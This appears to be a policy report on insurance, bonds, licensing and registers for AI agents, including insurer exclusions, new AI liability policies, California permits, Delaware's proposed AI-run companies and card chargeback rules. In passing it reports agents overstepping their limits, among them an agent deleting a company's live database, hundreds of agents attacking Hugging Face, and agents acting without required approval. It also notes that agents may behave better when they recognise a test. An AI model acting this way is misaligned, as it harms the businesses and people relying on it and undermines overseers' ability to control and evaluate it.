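Most American insurers build their policies from standard wording published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs arising out of generative AI. The second removes coverage only for defamation and similar wrongs, and the third applies to separate policies for products and finished work.

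The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association for insurance brokers. That definition would include almost any agent built on a language model. The exclusions change little for a purchasing agent, because general liability insurance never covered a customer's purely financial loss. A deployer whose agent runs machinery or writes about real people stands to lose more coverage.

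The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for professional liability, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies, which excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. The bookkeeping firm in the example would have relied on professional liability insurance, so this exclusion would leave many deployers without cover where they most need it. CSIS objects that an insurer could refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Plaintiffs who want an insurer to pay would then have a reason not to mention AI in their complaints.

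By September 2026 more than 60 insurance groups had asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives a lower approval rate than the figure of over 80 percent mentioned earlier. It reports that regulators had approved about 41 percent of the filings and rejected less than 1 percent, based on data from the research firm Insuraviews for January 1 to April 21. Most of the others were presumably still pending, so both approval rates suggest that regulators seldom refuse. When they did, their objections included overly broad wording and missing definitions.

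Seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of these filings. About 40 percent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy has reached its limit. A small deployer often has no such policy, so it would not notice the change until exclusions appeared in its main policy.

Some insurers have permission to use an AI exclusion but have not applied it. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption but noted that broad exclusions could drive customers away. The filings therefore show what insurers can do at renewal, but give little indication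 of how many businesses have already lost cover.

Verisk also confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents. Deployers will have more reason to worry if insurers add these exclusions to professional liability and cyber policies.

### What Cowbell's policy covers

In November 2026 the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that deploy AI agents, with sales to begin on January 1, 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident". Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists qualifying events, including an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. Manipulation by an outsider and a gradual decline in the model's performance also qualify.

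The policy covers several of the deployer's own losses.

| Cover | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Investigating the failure, isolating the agent and preserving evidence | A coding agent deletes a live database |
| Output correction | Correcting or withdrawing wrong output and telling those who received it | A chatbot gives customers the wrong refund rules |
| Direct transaction loss | Money the deployer cannot recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls | An agent pays for canceled orders |
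| Runaway cost | Unauthorized charges for AI use, for instance when an agent is stuck in a loop | An agent keeps launching more agents |
| "LLMjacking" | Charges for AI use by someone with stolen credentials | A thief runs his own work on the deployer's account |

Small differences in policy wording could decide a claim. One finance company paid $50,000 for calls its agent made to other software, and it is unclear whether those would count as charges for AI use.

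The policy may also pay for legal defense, damages and settlements. The announced list of claims includes discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage, but not a customer's purely financial loss. Yet in one of Cowbell's own examples, reported by Bacudo (2026) in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, an agent files tax returns using outdated rates and the bookkeeping firm's clients sue over the penalties, which are a purely financial loss. A deployer would need to read the full contract to know whether the policy covers such claims.

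Cowbell did not announce the policy's limits, price or exclusions. It will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators do not approve the wording or price, and that no state guaranty fund pays claims if the insurer fails. A law requiring cover would have to specify whether a non-admitted policy meets the requirement.

### Certified agents and guaranteed performance

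AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million each, but only if they meet AIUC-1, its own safety standard for agents. Fortune (2025) describes the standard as central to AIUC's approach from the company's launch in July 2025. Outside testers check customers against the standard every quarter. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became a named policyholder. Other businesses deploy those agents, so insuring ElevenLabs does not necessarily protect a shop whose voice agent promises a caller the wrong price.

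Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, works more like a product guarantee. The insurer and the customer agree on a measure of the AI system's performance, and the policy pays if results fall below it. For example, if a lender's screening tool is supposed to misread no more than 1 percent of applications but misreads 3 percent, the insurer pays, and nobody has to sue or prove negligence. This suits a system that repeats one measurable task better than it suits a general-purpose agent, which could complete 99.9 percent of its tasks correctly and still cause a large loss in one of the others, such as by deleting the company's database.

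Two other specialists offer broader liability cover. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, false output and regulatory violations. Testudo covers third parties' losses from AI errors, along with injury, defamation and leaked data. It insures businesses that use other companies' AI, but not the developers, who can buy other policies. AXA XL, by contrast, has since 2024 offered an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that use services such as ChatGPT.

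The limits of $25 million to $50 million are far below the sums at stake in lawsuits against large developers, but a two-person company would rarely need that much coverage. Small deployers are more likely to have trouble affording a policy or finding an insurer that will cover them.

### What insurers inspect before they sign

Insurers' inspections vary widely. AIUC requires certification and repeated testing, and Munich Re evaluates the system itself. Cowbell looks at how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority the agents have, and what rules govern their use. The Lloyd's insurer Beazley asks structured questions about how customers manage AI. Testudo promised not to conduct intrusive, time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but gives it less information for assessing customers.

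In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers about AI were based on opinion rather than data. It can also be hard to find out what an agent did and why after a failure. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, attributes this to sparse records and to behavior that can differ from one run to the next.

Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A business would have to give Harbor extensive access to its operations, and a fault in Harbor's software could expose all its customers at once.

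### Why insurers hold back

CSIS blames insurers' retreat mainly on a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards work, and they have too few past claims to estimate a typical loss. CSIS illustrates the second problem with losses it attributes to AI systems confidently producing false content, ranging from C$812 at Air Canada to Anthropic's US$1.5 billion settlement. That overstates the range, because Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and the US$25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, also on the list, was a fraud by criminals who used AI to impersonate executives. Losses from mistakes by a small firm's AI purchasing agent should vary much less, especially if the agent has a spending limit.

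Correlated loss is a more serious obstacle. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss, but not a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only new limit on what insurers can cover. They see the other limits as familiar problems or ones that better security should address.

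Insurers also cannot predict who will be liable when an agent causes a loss. A deployer can blame the developer's model, and the developer can reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access. Several large developers promise to protect business customers against copyright claims, but their contracts usually cap what they owe for other failures, which leaves deployers and their insurers with most of the risk.

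In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that these worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent cover already applies to AI and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. CSIS replies that that growth took about 20 years. Cowbell's launch, two months after the CSIS paper, supports Abraham and Sharkey's view where losses are small and separate. It is weak evidence about correlated losses, because an insurer can enter a market with low limits and leave after the first bad year.

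### The CSIS proposals

The first of four measures CSIS recommends in its September 2026 paper is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots have reported near misses since 1976, in return for some protection from enforcement. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The database looks like the most useful of the four measures for small deployers, because their insurers need to know how often ordinary agents make routine mistakes.

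CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad exclusions may be, identify the gaps in coverage those exclusions leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber losses. Some insurers would exclude AI in response, but their customers would at least find out before they file a claim.

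The third proposal is a government backstop for catastrophes, modeled on American nuclear insurance. In a sketch from AIUC's July report, cited by CSIS, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond the fund. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* summarizes the report's view that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. A backstop would do little for someone who loses $450 because of a purchasing agent's fault, unless thousands of other people lose money from the same fault.

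Finally, governments would license private organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Weil compares these verifiers to credit-rating agencies. CSIS responds that verifiers would need a public license, and that a new Connecticut law and an Ohio bill bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but verifiers would still depend on fees from those companies.

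Some versions would also weaken victims' claims. Under the Ohio bill, courts would presume that a verified company is not liable for the risks the verifier had checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid a serious risk. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so the victim of an ordinary mistake by a verified agent might get nothing even if the deployer is fully insured.

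### Mutual pools modeled on shipping

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes that AI companies insure one another, as shipowners have done since 1855. Shipowners formed nonprofit clubs because commercial insurers did not want to cover their new liabilities for injured crew and passengers. The clubs inspect ships and can raise a careless member's fees or refuse cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million among themselves and buy further insurance together for the largest ones.

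Afroze would start with three pools, for finance, hiring and health care. Developers and deployers above a certain size would have to join, for example those that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members with better safeguards would pay less. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover the money from members that had been negligent or broken its rules. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would cover the next $450 million, and outside insurers would cover anything above that.

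Compulsory membership would stop careful companies from staying out and leaving only the riskiest in the pool. But the size thresholds would exempt many of the small deployers that are least able to pay, and an AI agent that handles purchasing for restaurants would not fit into any of the three pools. Sharing losses across pools also works best when they don't all have large losses at once, and one faulty model could harm banks, employers and hospitals in the same week.

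### Surety bonds for agents

Leung and colleagues describe liability, cyber, crime and performance cover for AI agents, but no surety bonds. They surveyed insurance, so they could have missed a surety that writes such bonds.

Sureties could probably offer a small bond more easily than a new kind of insurance, because they could base their decision on the deployer's credit, as California's sureties do with contractors, without knowing anything about the agent.

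### What a mandate would do in this market

Compulsory insurance would give insurers many new customers, including careful deployers who now see no need for cover. Claims would also produce the loss records that insurers lack, but each insurer would keep its records to itself unless the law required sharing. Even with shared records, a change of AI models could quickly make old claims a poor guide to new ones.

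The same law would give insurers the veto that Faure and Li warned about, which can be powerful. According to CSIS, Iran's oil exports plummeted in 2012 after the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying the oil, because major ports would not admit uninsured ships. Insurers of AI agents could have a similar effect on a small deployer without acting together. If only three insurers sold suitable policies and each refused to cover its agent, the deployer would have to close.

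Insurers might sell policies that satisfy the law but pay for very little. If a state required only "$1 million of professional liability insurance", a deployer could comply with a policy containing W.R. Berkley's AI exclusion, and the deployer's customers would have no cover for the agent's mistakes. The law would have to list the losses that a policy must cover, such as unauthorized purchases and deleted data, and forbid exclusions for them.

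The more cover a law requires, the fewer insurers will sell it, at least at first. A state that made insurance compulsory in January 2027 would depend on a few specialist insurers, one of which had only just begun selling to small firms. The state could first require insurers to disclose whether they cover agents, then make insurance compulsory once several of them offered the cover the law would require at a known price.

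## Permits and registers for autonomous systems

A law that requires a bond or insurance must specify who has to obtain it, which is hard when a deployer can copy, change or move an AI agent in minutes. Regulators have already faced parts of this problem with self-driving cars and software that trades securities.

| Scheme | Who or what needs approval | Check beforehand | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
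| Self-driving cars in California | The manufacturer | Test mileage and written evidence of safety | $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance |
| Self-driving cars in Britain | The company that answers for the driving, and the operator of any car with nobody in charge | Whether the car drives safely and legally; the company's finances and reputation | Compulsory motor insurance |
| Trading algorithms in the United States | The people who design or supervise them | An exam on trading rules | The brokerage's own capital |
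| Trading algorithms for small investors in India | Each algorithm, and the firm that supplies it | The algorithm's description | The broker's capital and deposits |

### Self-driving cars

California issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. The manufacturer holds the permit, and it can be a company that adds driving software to another firm's cars. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code sets the required cover at $5 million, regardless of fleet size. The deployment rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 still refer to that section.

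The 2026 rules also require a "safety case", a document that explains how the car works and gives evidence on at least 14 areas of safety. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the department will judge this evidence itself and may bring in outside experts. An ordinary car needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can operate commercially without a driver, and a heavy truck needs a million.

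Mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because a car that crashed once every 33,000 miles on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of finishing 100,000 miles without a crash. The mileage requirement keeps out the worst systems, but the department bases most of its judgment on the safety case. It must find that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

By June 2026, 36 companies could test autonomous vehicles in California with a driver, and six had received permits to test without one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had acted against only two companies by then, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The first was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021 after a tiny rounding error shut down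 the driving system. The department quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators later found that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately and that only three cars were affected. The company got its permit back the next year, on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

The second was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 its robotaxis blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. The department's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits after claims that it had shown officials a video that paused before the dragging, and it never got them back.

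Press reports in 2024 put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, well above the $5 million requirement. General Motors could afford the difference, but a small company might not have been able to. The permit gave the state leverage over Cruise that the financial requirement did not, because $5 million was trivial to General Motors, while losing the right to operate ended Cruise's business.

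The new rules let the department reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car again. A regulator of AI agents could also lower an agent's spending limit or require human approval for purchases above a certain price. These limits matter because officials hesitate to use a penalty that closes a business. The rules also require a manufacturer to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message, while freight brokers get seven days to restore a depleted bond.

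Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorized company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, to answer for how a car drives itself. The company must name an individual responsible for the safety information it gives regulators. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under a 2018 act, the motor insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove whether the software or the operator failed. The government planned to start the full scheme in late 2027, so there is no record of suspensions yet.

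### Trading algorithms

Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages, has required the people mainly responsible for designing, significantly changing or supervising a trading algorithm to register and pass an exam for securities traders. FINRA can bar these people from the industry, but it does not test the algorithm itself.

The best-known failure in automated trading happened at the brokerage Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. An exam for programmers would probably not have prevented the failure. A federal rule already required brokerages to block orders beyond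 preset limits, and a working limit would have stopped the losses whoever had written the code. Knight survived only because investors put in new money, but the traders on the other side of its orders were paid.

India registers the algorithms as well. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued in 2025 and applied to all brokers from April 2026, the stock exchange gives each algorithm offered to small investors an identifier that every order must carry. The exchange can use it to shut off one faulty algorithm without interrupting the broker's other business. If customers cannot see an algorithm's logic, its supplier must register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again whenever the logic changes. The broker handles customers' complaints. The scheme is too new to have much of a record.

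Repeat registration suits an algorithm that follows a written rule, such as buying when a price crosses its average. An AI agent has no such rule for an exchange to read, and a small change to its instructions or memory can alter what it does.

### Registers and identifiers for AI agents

The lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a register for intelligent software in a 1996 article on liability for distributed AI. Developers would submit their agents to a "Turing Registry", which would test them and charge a premium based on risk, with higher premiums for more autonomous agents. The registry would pay for accidents involving certified agents without requiring proof of fault. Karnow expected no law to be necessary, because websites would refuse to deal with uncertified agents.

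The registry would combine certification with insurance, much as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does today. It would avoid having to find out whether the developer, the deployer or another program caused the loss, which is an even bigger problem now than in 1996. But the registry would need to price an agent's risk from tests alone, and a website that profits from traffic might not turn uncertified agents away.

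In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that the law require AI agents to be registered and businesses that deal with them to verify their registration. The duty to verify would resemble that of employers, who already face penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person may work in the country. Revoking an agent's registration would cut it off from customers and suppliers without anyone having to find the computer it runs on. Hadfield separately proposes a confidential government register of the most advanced models, where developers would disclose training data, test results and known risks.

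Registration mainly helps people identify whom to sue. A restaurant that receives 300 unwanted crates of lettuce may know only an agent's name and an e-mail address. Corporations solved this problem by filing an address where anyone can serve them with a lawsuit. Hadfield notes that if agents themselves could be sued, they would have to hold assets or insurance, but the proposal sets no amount.

Participants at an August 2026 workshop designed an identifier for AI agents that works somewhat like a license plate (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). A third-party registry would know which person or company stands behind the agent but would normally keep that secret. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more information, such as the agent's spending authority, underlying model and test results. After an accident, a court could order the registry to disclose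 the owner.

Voluntary identification needs no new legislation, so it is easy to introduce but also easy to avoid. *How to Count AIs* gives several reasons why it would fall short. Some agents would present false credentials, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the last problem. About 700 agents carried it out, according to an investigation described by Davis Wright Tremaine. Intruders do not present a license to the systems they break into. Identifiers could still help if the companies that rent out computing power had to record who was running each agent, but this would not help against an intruder using its own computers.

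### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, a company registered under a human owner's name but run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Each official act would carry a digital certificate, which a counterparty could check against a public register in a fraction of a second. The register could also show limits on authority, such as a $10,000 cap on what one agent may commit the company to. This would settle many disputes about authority, because an order above the limit would fail.

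The proposal's second, more speculative aim is to give the agents themselves a reason to obey the law. An A-corp that pays damages has less money for computing power, so agents with long-term goals should avoid causing harm and share control only with agents they can rely on. A-corps that organize themselves badly would run out of money and close. This might work for agents that plan over months, but it would not stop a purchasing agent from misreading "12 eggs" as "12 cartons", because the agent makes that mistake without considering the risk of a lawsuit.

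The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single person or company. The bill includes the most detailed financial requirement yet proposed for AI agents. AICs could operate only in a 30-month trial. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would admit applicants and could exempt them from other licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed.

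The Secretary of State would set a minimum level of capital. The AIC would have to hold at least that much in cash or very safe short-term securities, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. Insurance or a bond would not count. The owner would have to add money whenever the company fell short, and creditors could enforce that duty.

The draft also shields the owner from the AIC's debts, but the minimum capital requirement could undermine that protection. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has $150,000, and its agent causes $300,000 of harm. The owner is not directly liable, because the AIC had enough capital when the agent acted. But the AIC now needs more than $400,000 to cover both the damages and the minimum. Read literally, the draft requires the owner to add just over $250,000, which would pay the victims in full. Jenkins (2026) reports that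 the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the entity would protect its owners.

If courts adopted that reading, an AIC would give its owner a stronger reason to take care than an ordinary company does. But if they gave priority to the liability shield, victims could count only on the $150,000. This difference is important enough that legislators should settle the question before the first lawsuit.

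Other provisions would more clearly help victims. The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a deployer could not easily argue that nobody intended the harm. Officials could suspend a participant immediately. Before a transaction, the AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a temporary test and explain how to complain. But any dispute over the transaction would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and a restaurant in Oregon is unlikely to sue there over $450.

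The AIC's internal agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. The owner may change all of these freely as long as the summary stays correct, so a vague summary would allow almost any update. Records that companies submit would also be exempt from public disclosure, so insurers might learn little from the trial about how often such agents fail.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that without such an entity, autonomous businesses will move offshore or operate anonymously. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the industry partnership behind the plan. The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee requested documents about the plan in October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*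 (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19.

Argentina's government sent its congress a bill in May 2026 that would allow companies with no human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative, and a human founder would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This would protect early creditors better than people harmed years later.

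### Bills in Congress and private verifiers

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with at least 50 million American users to admit, on fair terms, the shopping agents and similar assistants their customers choose. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

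Registered agents would have to follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, keep real-time records of their actions, and avoid favoring their provider at the user's expense. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that violations could lead to deregistration, which would end a provider's guaranteed access to the platforms. The FTC could also seek civil penalties, possibly counted per user.

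These duties resemble the bond terms in the earlier purchasing agent example, but no surety or insurer backs them. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Under the bill, the FTC might punish the provider while the user still had to pay for the room. The restaurant company's agent would need to register to use the bill's guaranteed access to a giant online store, but not to order from a regional wholesaler's website.

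Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act after the Hugging Face attack. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs and a continuously updated inventory of every agent an organization runs. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push new federal contractors to meet them. PocketOS might have kept its database if an inventory had listed what its agent's access token could delete. Logs would also make bond claims easier to settle.

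Other schemes rely on private companies to do the checking. Warner's bill would let recognized bodies certify agents, and regulators would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise. This presumption applies to the bill's own duties, whereas the one in the Ohio bill would directly weaken victims' claims. In a plan that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, governments would set a target, such as a maximum error rate, and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet it. Each private regulator would have to keep showing that its methods met the target. This requirement partly answers Weil's objection that verifiers depend on fees from the companies they check, but only where the government can measure results, which is easier for unauthorized purchases than for rare catastrophes.

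By December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have required ordinary commercial deployers of AI agents to post a bond or buy insurance for what their agents do. Existing requirements still apply in some trades, so a freight broker needs its $75,000 bond whether a person or an AI agent books the trucks.

### Testing software and examining people

A licensing board can test AI agents more extensively than electricians, whom it can watch wire only a room or two. It can give an agent thousands of practice orders overnight, including traps such as a forged invoice or a price that changes at checkout.

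Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a purchasing agent makes fewer than one unauthorized purchase in 10,000 orders. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 practice orders without a mistake, so a clean result would be fairly strong evidence. At 10 cents an order, the test would cost $3,000. The result would also apply to every identical copy of the agent, whereas each new electrician needs a separate exam.

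A new model could make an agent's test results worthless overnight, whereas an electrician's skills change little in the month after passing a test. Repeating the full test after weekly updates would cost $156,000 a year, which a two-person company probably cannot afford. A shorter test of 3,000 orders would cost $300 each time, but finding no errors would only be good evidence that the error rate was below one in 1,000. A sensible rule might require the short test after minor changes and the long one after a change of model.

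Practice orders used to test a purchasing agent have to resemble real ones, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use. A regulator could also sample the agent's real transactions. Midwife licensing suggests that tests help when they address what causes harm. For a purchasing agent, that means checking whether it respects limits and resists fraud, which matters much more than its general knowledge of food prices.

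### What should hold the license

Regulators could license the model, one version of the agent, a particular deployment (the agent together with its tools, limits and task), the deployer, or a named person. The table shows how each choice would work for the restaurant company's agent.

| License holder | The company runs 1,000 copies | The model changes overnight | Someone runs the agent from abroad |
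|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One license covers them all | Every deployer loses permission, or an untested model keeps its license | Anyone can run a downloadable model |
| Version | Covered while identical | The agent stops until someone approves it | The version may be licensed but its user unreachable |
| Deployment | Covered up to a total spending limit | The change needs approval only if it is on a list | Sellers have to check the register |
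| Deployer | Covered, though possible losses grow | The license continues, and the deployer has to retest | The deployer needs a local contact and money within reach |
| Named person | Covered, but nobody can watch 1,000 agents | The person answers for the change | A local board has little power over the person |

Licensing the model would let a handful of developers do expensive tests once for thousands of deployers, but it would not cover a deployer's access tokens, spending limits or ability to pay. The model that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so without a token that allowed deletion. Model licensing makes more sense as an additional duty on developers, who could be required to warn deployers before an update.

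Requiring a license for each version would keep test results current but could make agents less safe. If the developer fixed a security hole, a restaurant company using the agent would have to run the old version or shut the agent down until the new one was licensed. Agents also change through their memory and instructions. *How to Count AIs* compares this to a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time, with no obvious moment when it becomes a different ship.

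California lists seven kinds of change to a self-driving car service that need a new approval, from the level of automation to the days on which the cars run. A similar list for AI agents that make purchases might include a new model, a higher spending limit, and access to a new kind of account. The deployer could install security fixes at once and report them afterward. This approach works best when the license covers the deployment rather than the model alone, because the list can then include changes to tools and limits.

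Counting copies of an agent is pointless when a deployer can create and delete hundreds in an hour. The regulator could instead limit the total that all copies may spend before someone reviews the orders. If each copy may spend $500, a company with a $300,000 bond could run up to 600 at once without their combined limit exceeding the bond. A payment company could enforce the limit automatically.

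The deployer is still the best party to hold the main license, because a bond or policy has to cover it. However, its owners can open a new company after losing the license, as some contractors did. Naming a responsible person would make this harder, because the person's record would follow them to the next company. A person alone is a poor license holder, though, because a company can pay to use someone's name, as some California contractors do, and few individuals could pay for a large failure.

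The software should not hold the license. Losing a license can end an electrician's career, but a deployer can copy a banned agent and rename it. A Delaware law signed in April 2026 already bars AI agents from holding licenses as nurses or physicians, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026).

Together, these points favor licensing the deployer, attaching a register of its deployments to the license, and naming a person to answer the regulator's questions. All copies of a deployment would share one identifier, so a regulator could stop one faulty agent without closing the company. India's exchanges can stop a trading algorithm in the same way.

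Agents run from abroad would remain the hardest to control. A state could require foreign deployers to name a local contact and keep a bond or deposit in the country, and require large marketplaces and payment companies to refuse unregistered agents. These rules would reach most agents that buy from well-known sellers, but not those that pay in cryptocurrency or deal with sellers who don't check registration. A regulator could do little about those agents beyond warning the public.

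## Escrow, reserves and collateral for agent transactions

When a customer pays by card and the seller closes before delivering, the customer can usually get the money back. The card networks' private rules make the seller's bank guarantee the refund, without any bond or insurance law. Several groups have designed similar guarantees for AI agents, in which the agent's provider locks up money before the agent starts work. The provider, meaning the company that offers the agent to users, may be the developer, the deployer or both.

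### The guarantee behind a card payment

A card sale involves two banks, the issuer that gave the customer the card and the acquirer that handles payments for the merchant. If the customer disputes a charge, the issuer credits the customer first. The acquirer then passes the cost to the merchant, which is called a chargeback, and bears the loss if the merchant cannot pay. This description comes from *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells merchants help with disputes.

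Suppose an online travel agency sells $200,000 of flights and closes before anyone travels. If the acquirer has held back 10 percent of the sales as a reserve, it can use that $20,000 for refunds but loses the other $180,000. Like a surety, the acquirer therefore has good reason to check merchants before accepting them, hold larger reserves from risky ones, and drop those with too many disputes.

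The guarantee protects customers from a seller's failures, but an agent's mistake is usually on the buyer's side. When an agent orders the wrong quantity, for example, the shop delivers that quantity. If the customer disputes the charge and wins, the shop pays, because the networks' rules do not make the agent's provider liable for chargebacks.

A shop could even lose its ability to take cards. In the United States, Visa's monitoring program applies to merchants whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5 percent of their online Visa sales. In an example from Chargeflow, agents place a fifth of a shop's orders, and customers dispute 6 percent of those but only 0.6 percent of the rest. The overall rate is then 1.68 percent, which is above Visa's threshold. Chargeflow made up these figures, and it profits when merchants worry about disputes. Still, the agent's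 provider is often best placed to prevent its mistakes and has little reason to do so under the card system.

### How the card networks adapted to agents

Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that agent providers must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits, and keep records. The October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for a registered provider's actions, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa can disqualify a provider, but it has not created a separate procedure for agent disputes. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute code for them, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

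Visa's new rule moves losses toward the cardholder and again assigns none to the provider. Its effect is uncertain because federal law still lets credit card customers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects merchants to bear those losses in practice. For now, Chargeflow describes the usual outcomes as follows.

| What happened | Who usually bears the loss |
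|---|---|
| The customer denies authorizing a purchase made through a network's agent program | The issuer |
| The customer denies authorizing a purchase by an agent that entered card details at an ordinary checkout | The merchant |
| The customer accepts that the agent acted, but the item, quantity or price is wrong | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the customer's instructions and the listing |

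Businesses that let their agents pay by bank transfer have much less protection. Even an unauthorized payment generally binds the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreed security procedure.

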